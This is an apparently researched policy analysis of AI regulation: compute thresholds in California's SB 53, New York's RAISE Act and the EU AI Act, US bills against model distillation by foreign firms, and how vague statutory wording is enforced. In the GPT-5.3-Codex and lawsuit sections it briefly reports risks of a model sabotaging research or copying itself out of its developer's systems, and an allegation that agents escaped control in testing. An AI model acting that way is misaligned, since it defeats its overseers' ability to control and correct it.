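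The rule is less clear about distillation. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* says that the operations counted included later fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data. That exclusion alone does not settle whether the operations a teacher model used to write synthetic data counted. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) marks the rule as defunct, but a copy of the federal regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still contained the rule's 25 per cent limit on fine-tuning in certain foreign data centres.

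The next table applies the other tests to the same student model, which has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of them private output from the flagship. It assumes that 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

| Test | Figure for the student | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Benchmark scores | Yes, if similar to a model above 10^26 |
| SB 1047 after the change | 6.3 × 10^24 operations, $6.3 million | No |
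| Original RAISE Act | $6.3 million, against a minimum of $5 million | Arguably, if its capabilities are similar to the flagship's |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | 6.3 × 10^24 operations | No |
| EU AI Act | 1.13 × 10^25 operations | Presumed to have systemic risk |

### What a count of operations misses

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before training. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how many operations they will use, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. No one has to agree on which benchmarks matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability but points out that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

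They also describe how the proxy has weakened. Early rules concentrated on pre-training, but reinforcement learning and test-time compute (the computing a model uses while it works on an answer) have become more important. New York's definition counts reinforcement learning but not test-time compute, so a developer can make a released model more capable, without changing its legal status, by letting it work for longer.

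Adding test-time compute to the total would not help much. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens of output. If the model had 500 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, writing those tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or around a tenth of one per cent of New York's threshold. Reading back earlier work would add to that. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would still be below the threshold after doing this, and it would be strange to call it less dangerous than one that took 1.1 × 10^26 and answered every question immediately.

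Distilled students are the other large gap. In their review of the research, Ravindran and colleagues conclude that distillation can give small models new reasoning patterns that large ones developed through reinforcement learning. They add that improvements still depend on the large teachers, which partly justifies the threshold. If dangerous abilities appear first in models above 10^26 operations, the law makes the teacher's developer assess them, and officials get some warning of what distilled students may be able to do a year later. But nobody has to test the student itself, and its maker may have removed safeguards that the teacher had.

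A compute threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to examine first than for deciding which ones are safe to ignore. The EU's combination of a threshold and a power to designate models reflects this, while New York and California use only a threshold.

### Regulating the company instead

Legislators could avoid much of this counting by basing the main test on the company. A law might apply to any AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue, or more than a set amount of research spending, and cover all the models it trains. Brundage and colleagues note that revenue and expenditure thresholds are already common in regulation. They argue that auditors should examine a company as a whole, because risk also comes from its security, management and the systems it uses only internally, though they do not propose either threshold as the trigger for audits.

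The amended RAISE Act's revenue test applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers, and the required safety framework covers only their frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A laboratory with $20 billion in revenue can therefore leave its student model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, out of the framework. SB 53's whistleblower chapter, by contrast, also covers a frontier developer's smaller models.

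Extending the framework in the same way would cover every student model a large laboratory makes, whether by supervised learning, reinforcement learning or a future method. The laboratory could no longer avoid coverage by changing a student's size or starting from new weights. The extension would add paperwork for harmless models, but legislators could limit this by requiring only a short screening test for smaller models.

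Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a poor measure of how advanced a company's research is. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing would fall below a $500 million revenue threshold while training some of the world's most capable models, whereas a bank with a small AI team would be far above it. A research spending threshold would cover the laboratory and exclude the bank, provided that the law counted only spending on AI development. Companies would argue about which salaries and chips belonged in that total, and some would move work to affiliates or contractors unless the law counted their spending too.

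Neither version of the company test would cover a start-up that spends $6 million distilling a rival's flagship, because it has little revenue or research spending. The test would cover large laboratories' own student models, which are probably the most widely used. For cheap student models made by outsiders, legislators would still need a test of the model itself, such as the EU's power to designate models, or some way to stop outsiders from copying the flagship.

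## Laws against copying a model by distillation

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to stop outsiders from copying American flagship models. The federal bills concern whether a student model's developer had permission to distill the teacher model, while New York's abandoned clause concerned whether a distilled model was dangerous enough to regulate.

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, uses "model extraction" and "distillation" interchangeably in WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. The bill uses only "model extraction". The difference matters because a company can distil its own flagship model without extracting anything from another company.

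### The allegations

According to the Office of Senator Schiff's summary of a related bill, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Those exchanges are 20 times as many as the samples DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. OpenAI and Google have released similar reports, according to the summary.

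The White House made the same accusation in April 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a memorandum, NSTM-4, that science adviser Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April, and Schiff's summary quotes the White House as accusing China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In July, a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. The NSA, FBI and CISA warned in September of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American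 models.

All of these claims come from the accusers. Anthropic can tell from its records that accounts were false and how many answers they collected, but not what the account holders did with those answers. Its figures are therefore much better evidence of unauthorised access than of how much any Chinese model gained. A resemblance between two models proves little, since a student model can also pick up a teacher model's answers from ordinary web pages.

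### Where the bills stand

Huizenga and Representative John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the policy research group IAPS. In June Huizenga offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The proposal had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

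The U.S. Senate companion bill is S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 5 August, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee.

Under both bills, federal officials would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks". They would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Under the House bill, a committee of officials would then vote on whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology such as advanced chips, and the president "may" freeze the attacker's assets. The Senate bill would make both steps mandatory ("shall"), though the president could waive either by certifying that the waiver was in the national interest.

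The House text also limits the Entity List vote to attacks that officials identify after completing their first assessment. A company that distilled Claude in 2026 and then stopped could have its assets frozen but would not be subject to that vote. The Senate bill has no such limit.

Lighter measures are also pending. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help AI companies work together against model theft (Office of Senator Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill from October would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). A vague definition does less damage in bills like these, because nobody loses property or access to chips if the guidance is too broad.

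The executive branch has so far mostly made accusations and issued warnings. After the April memorandum, IAPS asked the White House to state publicly which legal powers it intended to use against attackers. In November, Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions.

### What makes copying an "attack"

H.R. 8283 defines a model extraction attack as the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

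- It gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses "fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials".
- It violates terms of use that "specifically prohibit" using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The BLADE Act's definition is almost identical. Under both bills, training is not an attack if it complies with the owner's terms or falls within a "permitted exception", a phrase neither bill defines. It probably means exceptions that the owner has granted, because the words around it are all about the owner's permission, though a researcher might argue that it includes fair use under copyright law.

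Under the third condition, a private contract can determine who counts as an attacker. If an owner changes its terms to ban training on outputs, a customer abroad who continues an existing training project becomes an attacker, even without deceiving anyone. The first condition may go even further, because it mentions "contractual" access controls without requiring the contract to ban training specifically.

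The purpose of the extraction must be to build or improve another model, but the person doing it need not know that it is unauthorised. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. By contrast, someone who supplies accounts to others is covered only if they act "knowingly and intentionally".

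Neither bill sets a minimum scale, although the BLADE Act has "large-scale" in its title. Volume is only evidence of purpose, so 500 answers could be enough if the purpose was clear from an email.

The bills cover only foreign attackers, so an American company that carried out a model extraction attack on a rival would not be covered. They name China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia as "countries of concern", and officials could add others from an existing export-control list. The definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack, so a start-up in Paris with no connection to China would qualify by carrying one out.

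In the House version, the three conditions apply to "such querying", which suggests that an attacker must have put questions to the model. The Senate bill replaces "querying" with "extraction", and the difference could matter in court. WIRX reports that Huizenga wants to stop the copying of model weights. Someone who stole weights from a server would not have queried the model, so "extraction" fits that theft better.

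### Why size drops out

| Question | Original RAISE Act | Federal bills |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner's consent matter? | No | Yes, it is decisive |
| Must the student be smaller than the teacher? | Yes | No |
| Must it have similar capabilities? | Yes | No |
| Must the training be supervised learning? | Yes | No |
| Which teachers count? | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Any closed model with a US owner |
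| Is there a minimum scale? | $5 million in compute cost | No |
| Whose conduct is covered? | Large developers' | Foreign persons' |

Suppose a foreign company collects millions of programming answers without permission and uses them to improve a flagship model twice the size of the teacher. The student may be better than the teacher at programming and worse at everything else, but neither this nor its size reduces what the company took. The word "improve" is enough to bring this case within the federal definition, which avoids the arguments about parameter counts and benchmark scores that New York's wording would have caused.

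The drawback is that nobody can identify an attack by examining the student model. If two companies trained identical models on identical answers, but a contract forbade only one of them from doing so, only that company would be an attacker.

### Three cases

The original RAISE Act would have covered the student model in the earlier example, where an American laboratory spends $8 million distilling its own flagship. The federal bills would not cover it, even if it were very good at helping people make pathogens, because the owner consented to the distillation.

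In the second case, a university in Toronto buys 50,000 answers from a closed American model, under its own name, and trains a small model on them to study how student models inherit a teacher model's mistakes. If the owner's terms allow this, it is not an attack. If they prohibit all training on outputs, the university meets every part of the definition and becomes an entity of concern, even though Canada is not a country of concern. Under the BLADE Act, officials who identified the university as an attacker would have to put it on the Entity List unless the president intervened. If the terms banned only training *competing* models, there would be a dispute about whether a research model counts as one.

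Officials would presumably take no action against the university. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the House bill would likely affect very few people and entities. But the university's lawyers would have to advise it on the text, which has no exemption for research. A university in Michigan could do the same study without risk under either bill and would have to consider only the contract and other existing law.

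The result is less clear if the Toronto university buys the answers from an American data company, because the company that queried the model is not foreign. A Chinese laboratory could benefit from the same gap. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models, though this finding may refer mainly to data other than model answers.

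Finally, in the easy case, a Chinese company uses 10,000 false accounts to collect eight million answers and trains a model on them. The credentials are fraudulent, the company has probably met the other two conditions, and the coordination between accounts is good evidence of purpose. The company's best defence would be that it was only testing the model it queried, which would be hard to believe if it released its own new model two months later. Under New York's original wording, the false accounts would have been irrelevant.

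### If the statutes swapped definitions

A federal theft law that used New York's definition of knowledge distillation would treat a laboratory's distillation of its own flagship model, or a customer's licensed distillation, as theft, because the definition does not mention consent. It would also exempt a company that used stolen answers to build a larger model, to copy a single skill, or to run reinforcement learning with the stolen model scoring the outputs.

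If New York had used the federal definition, its safety law would not have covered models that large laboratories distilled from their own models. It would also have missed models distilled from open-weight ones, since the federal definition protects only closed models. And unless New York had kept its $5 million minimum, a hobbyist's toy chatbot trained on a few hundred forbidden answers would have counted as a frontier model.

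Worse, a private company would have decided which models the safety law covered. A laboratory could have exempted a customer's dangerous student model by giving the customer permission to train it. The laboratory's consent determines whether it has a complaint against the customer, but the people the model might hurt are not parties to their contract.

Loose descriptions of distillation can cause this sort of confusion. Hansen describes it as a process in which a company uses "false accounts" to train its model on an existing one, which makes fraud part of the definition. A safety law that used this description would miss nearly all distillation, and a research law that used it might ban something laboratories do every day.

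### Should Congress legislate?

Supporters of these laws argue that distillation undermines US export controls on AI chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls it a loophole because a Chinese company can distil an American model instead of training its own from scratch. That is partly right, but the company still needs chips to train the student model and run it for customers.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, adds the safety argument that a student model can inherit the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but the center thinks existing tools are unlikely to be enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns. American prosecutors can do little to an engineer in Beijing, while export restrictions and asset freezes at least penalize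 the engineer's employer.

Sanctions are a sensible response to fraud on that scale, and most of the criticism concerns how much else the definition covers. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports H.R. 8283 but calls for changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics say terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. The critics would instead limit sanctions to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of capabilities, and would expressly protect open-source development and safety research.

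People worry that the present wording could cover evaluations. Suppose a safety institute in London sends 40,000 hacking problems to an American model through several accounts, then shares the results with a British developer about to release its own model. The volume, the focus on one capability, the use of several accounts and the timing all match the bills' list of evidence. The institute could answer that it was measuring capabilities, not extracting them, but the bills don't define "extracting", and the developer may well use the results to improve its model.

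These laws also threaten competition. A foreign start-up might ask a closed model to fix bugs in its own training code, in breach of terms that ban using outputs to develop other models. Fixing bugs is very different from copying the model, but "develop" is broad enough for the model's owner, often a competitor, to accuse the start-up of copying.

Officials might find it hard to check such accusations. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sharing threat information and preparing the required reports would take the equivalent of five full-time employees, so the government would probably depend heavily on evidence from the model owners. The bills protect the owners' confidential information and do not require officials to publish the evidence behind a listing. Critics have proposed a public summary of the evidence in each case, which would help and could still let an owner keep its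 detection methods secret.

The better definition would require both fraud and systematic extraction. It would cover the 24,000 accounts and exclude the Toronto university, the London institute and the start-up with bugs in its code. It would not cover a foreign company that opened one account under its real name and collected five million answers in breach of the terms, but the model's owner would know whom to sue and which account to close.

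## Enforcing and complying with unclear definitions

Congress can still narrow its definition of a model extraction attack, because neither bill has passed. New York's attorney general would have had to enforce the original RAISE Act as written. The hardest provision to apply would have been the ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, because the Act did not define "unreasonable."

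### What the attorney general would have had to prove

In a suit over the ban, the attorney general would have had to show that, more likely than not, the defendant was a large developer, the model was a frontier model, the defendant had deployed it, and the deployment created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Invoices and release notes could have settled the first three, but the fourth was a prediction. The ban did not require that anyone had been harmed, so the parties would have argued about how likely critical harm was and whether that likelihood was too high.

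The text published by the New York State Senate prohibited false statements only if a developer made them "knowingly", but its deployment ban had no such condition. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe could still have violated the ban.

A court would probably have borrowed its idea of reasonableness from negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is unreasonable if

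B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $4 million a year and would prevent an attack that kills 200 people. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use, the loss L is $2.6 billion. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss P × L is $26 million and the developer should pay for the safeguard, but at 1 in 10,000 it is only $260,000 and the developer need not. The break-even point is 1 in 650. An honest compliance officer could easily be unsure whether a new model's risk is above or below that, because there is hardly any record of past attacks from which to estimate the probability.

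The actual ban would have been harder to apply than this example, because the only adequate precaution might have been to withhold the model. The Act did not specify whether a court should then consider the losses to users, such as a hospital that relies on the model to find flaws in its own network.

Before a release, the compliance officer could have known whether the Act applied, what the company's tests had found and which safeguards competitors used. Matching those safeguards would have helped but would not have been a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned of a storm, even though owners did not generally supply them.

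Penalties depended on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $10 million is less than four and a half hours of revenue. An injunction was the more serious threat, since a court could have ordered the company to take the model off the market.

### The company writes the test

The central section of the amended Act, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles ten subjects, but the Act does not ban unreasonable risk. One of the ten subjects is the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, so each company turns the statutory definition into tests its engineers can run.

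| Question | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main duty? | Do not deploy at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Who decides how much risk is too much? | A court, usually after release | Mostly the developer, before release |
| When is a false statement a violation? | If the developer makes it knowingly | If it is materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
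| What is the maximum penalty? | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Violations of a framework can be much easier to prove. Suppose one company promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for its ability to help with pathogens, then releases a model after only one has tested it. The attorney general needs little more than the framework and the dates of the tests and the release. A second company promises only "appropriate external input" and releases an equally dangerous model after a phone call with a consultant. The first company has broken the law and the second probably has not, even though the first did more testing. Companies therefore have a legal reason to make few promises and to word them vaguely.

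The requirement to describe practices "in detail" gives the attorney general some response to the second company, but the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. California has the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state must make as it implements SB 53.

A company can also narrow a definition while restating it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with these laws, refers to risks of "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas the statutes count deaths and serious injuries together. The word "including" comes before that passage, so OpenAI can say the framework covers injuries too. But an engineer working from the framework might not think to test for an attack that would injure 500 people and kill ten.

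A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. The attorney general's best response would be to argue that leaving the old version online was a misleading statement about the developer's compliance.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework, and so fails to follow it, has no equivalent defence in that section. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation. California's SB 53 has the same structure, and a dispute over a misread framework arose within six weeks after the law took effect.

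### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at that level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

Some of those risks arise inside the company, because a model that is good at hacking might sabotage research or copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from before the dispute, High cyber capability "probably" triggers the framework's safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment".

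The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group interpreted High cyber capability as enough to require them.

OpenAI had already answered in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were necessary "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". It explained that it had meant they were necessary when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

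OpenAI's defence depended heavily on that reading. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

Under its reading, OpenAI also had to measure long-range autonomy, but it said it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Some of OpenAI's own results are also evidence of autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which the company took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it keep making progress after tens of hours. These results don't prove that the model could evade OpenAI's staff for weeks, which is a much harder task than a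 simulated attack.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about the model's cyber capability and its autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that cyber capability was High, but classified it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. A rule in the framework for cases of doubt would have prevented much of the dispute.

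The Midas Project's reading of the framework is the better one. The LessWrong post had already given nearly the same reading, and OpenAI conceded that its wording could give that impression. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The word "probably" in the LessWrong post is modest evidence for OpenAI.

An ambiguous term in OpenAI's framework is more naturally compared to one in a contract, which courts often read against the party that drafted it. OpenAI could argue in court that judges usually resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour, but that principle protects people from unclear rules written by the state, and OpenAI wrote this rule itself. If courts applied the principle here, developers would be safest publishing the vaguest frameworks.

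The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had followed by early December 2026.

### A more specific promise

It later became less clear which of OpenAI's documents was binding. Nolan's February article treats the Preparedness Framework as enforceable under SB 53, but Nolan's later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), calls it a voluntary commitment. By then, OpenAI had published the Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes.

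The distinction matters because the Preparedness Framework contains the stronger promise. In it, OpenAI commits to halting development of any model that reaches "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way to reach that level in cybersecurity requires a model to develop previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that OpenAI's models had reached it in July, but accepted that this phrase was open to interpretation. It might mean that exploits of any severity count, or that the model must show it can produce the most severe ones too.

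The Midas Project's next complaint concerned much clearer wording. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It did assess them under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

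This allegation is much easier to check than the one in February, because nobody disputes what a risk tier is. OpenAI might answer that it assigned the tiers privately. The question would then be whether its public reports adequately summarised the results of its assessments, as SB 53 requires.

The penalty is harder to predict. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so the maximum is $3 million if each of the three releases is one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers is. Either sum may be cheaper than compliance. Delaying a model that would bring in $2 billion a year by one week costs about $38 million in revenue.

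### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The older laws are much broader because neither requires 50 victims or one of the listed pathways. The attorney general can therefore avoid the questions about deception and evaluations that made the breach hard to classify under SB 53. A company's published policies still matter, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled customers about its safeguards. California's unfair competition law sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations could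 bring the same penalty as SB 53's maximum for one. Courts have considerable freedom in counting violations.

This breadth makes it harder for other companies to learn what they must do. OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The objection would be weaker if the state could point to a specific rule that OpenAI had broken and its competitors had followed. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and a prosecutor may reasonably begin with the company that has the worst known record.

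Even with clearer definitions, the state would still have had a problem with evidence. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint describes the company's responses as mostly public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

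### The constitutional rule against vague laws

A defendant in the United States can also argue that a law is too vague to enforce. The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, and courts have long held that a law violates due process if people cannot tell what it prohibits. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because workers in the same trade earned different amounts and it was unclear where a locality ended.

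Vague laws also let officials choose whom to punish. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court called this the more important concern.

Courts apply the test less strictly to business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld an ordinance that required a shop to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Its reasons would also help a state defend an AI law. Businesses can be expected to read the rules that affect them and can often ask officials what a rule means, and civil penalties are less severe than prison. But the Court said that a stricter test applies if a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech, so a developer would probably argue that limits on releasing a model are limits on speech.

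An intent requirement can save a law that might otherwise be struck down as vague. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on charging an "unreasonable" price for necessities. In *United States v. National Dairy Products Corp.* (1963), it upheld a criminal ban on "unreasonably low prices", as applied to a company accused of selling below cost to destroy competitors. A seller with that purpose has less reason to complain that the law gave no warning.

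New York's deployment ban had no intent requirement, which was its main weakness under these cases, but it would probably have survived a challenge to the whole provision. Its penalties were civil, its targets were companies with large legal departments, and juries routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. The Court also accepted in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that even a criminal antitrust law may depend on a judgment of degree. A developer would have had a better chance of defeating a particular lawsuit by showing that nothing available before the release could have warned it that the risk was too high.

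### Recent challenges

Courts can still block civil rules for businesses when the rules are unclear. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* kept a block on parts of California's law on online services for children. The court found that the law's restrictions on using data and on "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) did not "clearly delineate the proscribed conduct". This is not an AI law, but its wording is similar. One data rule prohibits uses that a business "knows, or has reason to know" are materially detrimental to a child's well-being. The knowledge requirement does not help much if the business cannot tell which uses count as materially detrimental.

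The closest AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish "a high-level summary" of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court in January 2026 to block it. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI argued that the law was too vague, took its trade secrets without compensation, and violated its free speech rights.

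The phrase "high-level summary" in AB 2013 is open to interpretation. Both "web pages, books and computer code" and a 300-page list of sources are summaries of a training set. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that the statute does not specify the level of detail and that the attorney general had issued no guidance. AB 2013 also has no enforcement clause, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the unfair competition law.

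Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request on 4 March. He criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the order as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which is less than the likelihood of success a company normally has to show. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy covers the free speech part of the ruling in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

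The decision left the law in force during the case but did not finally settle whether its wording is clear enough. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November and that the court had published no decision ten days later.

The ruling suggests that a developer challenging a frontier AI law as vague is unlikely to succeed by listing everything an attorney general might someday argue. It would have a stronger case if it showed that the law can be read in two incompatible ways when applied to a specific model and its test results. The *NetChoice* decision is a warning to legislators that courts can still find business rules too vague before anyone enforces them.

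### Two ways for wording to fail

Vague wording causes problems even if it is constitutional. Suppose a company believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will find its new model's risk unreasonable and order the model off the market, at a cost of $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company could rationally spend tens of millions on extra safeguards, or withhold the model even if it is safe. A smaller company might not be able to afford the safeguards or the lawsuit. An attorney general can choose whom to sue, and companies learn what the rule means only through years of cases.

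Over-specific wording makes companies' obligations clear but lets them design around the rule, for example by padding a distilled model with unused parameters. Unexpected events can also fall just outside the text, as the Hugging Face breach did in the view of California officials quoted by Pho.

| Problem | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Examples in the statute | Companies may treat anything not listed as allowed |
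| Vague wording | Safe harbour | Companies may do only what it requires |
| Vague wording | Official guidance | It can be slow, and a court may disagree with it |
| Over-specific wording | Residual clause | It can be vague itself |
| Over-specific wording | Anti-avoidance clause | The state must prove a purpose |

Examples are the simplest way to clarify a word such as "unreasonable". The original Act could have included an example of clear compliance and one of a clear violation, such as releasing a model with no safeguards after the company's own tests showed that it could guide novices through making a nerve agent. These examples would not settle the difficult cases in between, but courts could compare those cases with them.

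A safe harbour protects a company that takes specified steps. The amended Act has a very small one, which concerns only the format of disclosure. A developer that puts the required information in a system card, a document many developers publish anyway, "shall be deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish a transparency report. A broader clause could presume that a risk was reasonable if an independent auditor had tested the model and approved its safeguards. The presumption should be open to challenge, since an auditor can miss a danger or test for the wrong one.

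Regulators can issue guidance on questions that legislators did not foresee. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned transaction to the Justice Department and ask for an opinion, which the department must give within 30 days. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the transaction is lawful. Few companies have used the procedure, probably because asking means disclosing their plans to a prosecutor. AI developers might be just as reluctant, although they would have more reason to request an opinion if misreading a definition could force their main product off the market.

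Drafters usually fix an over-specific list by adding a residual clause, which covers anything similar to the listed items. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how such a clause can fail. A federal sentencing law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court had tried to interpret the clause in four cases before striking it down. The listed crimes had too little in common, and judges had to estimate the risk of an imaginary typical offence instead of the risk of what the defendant had done.

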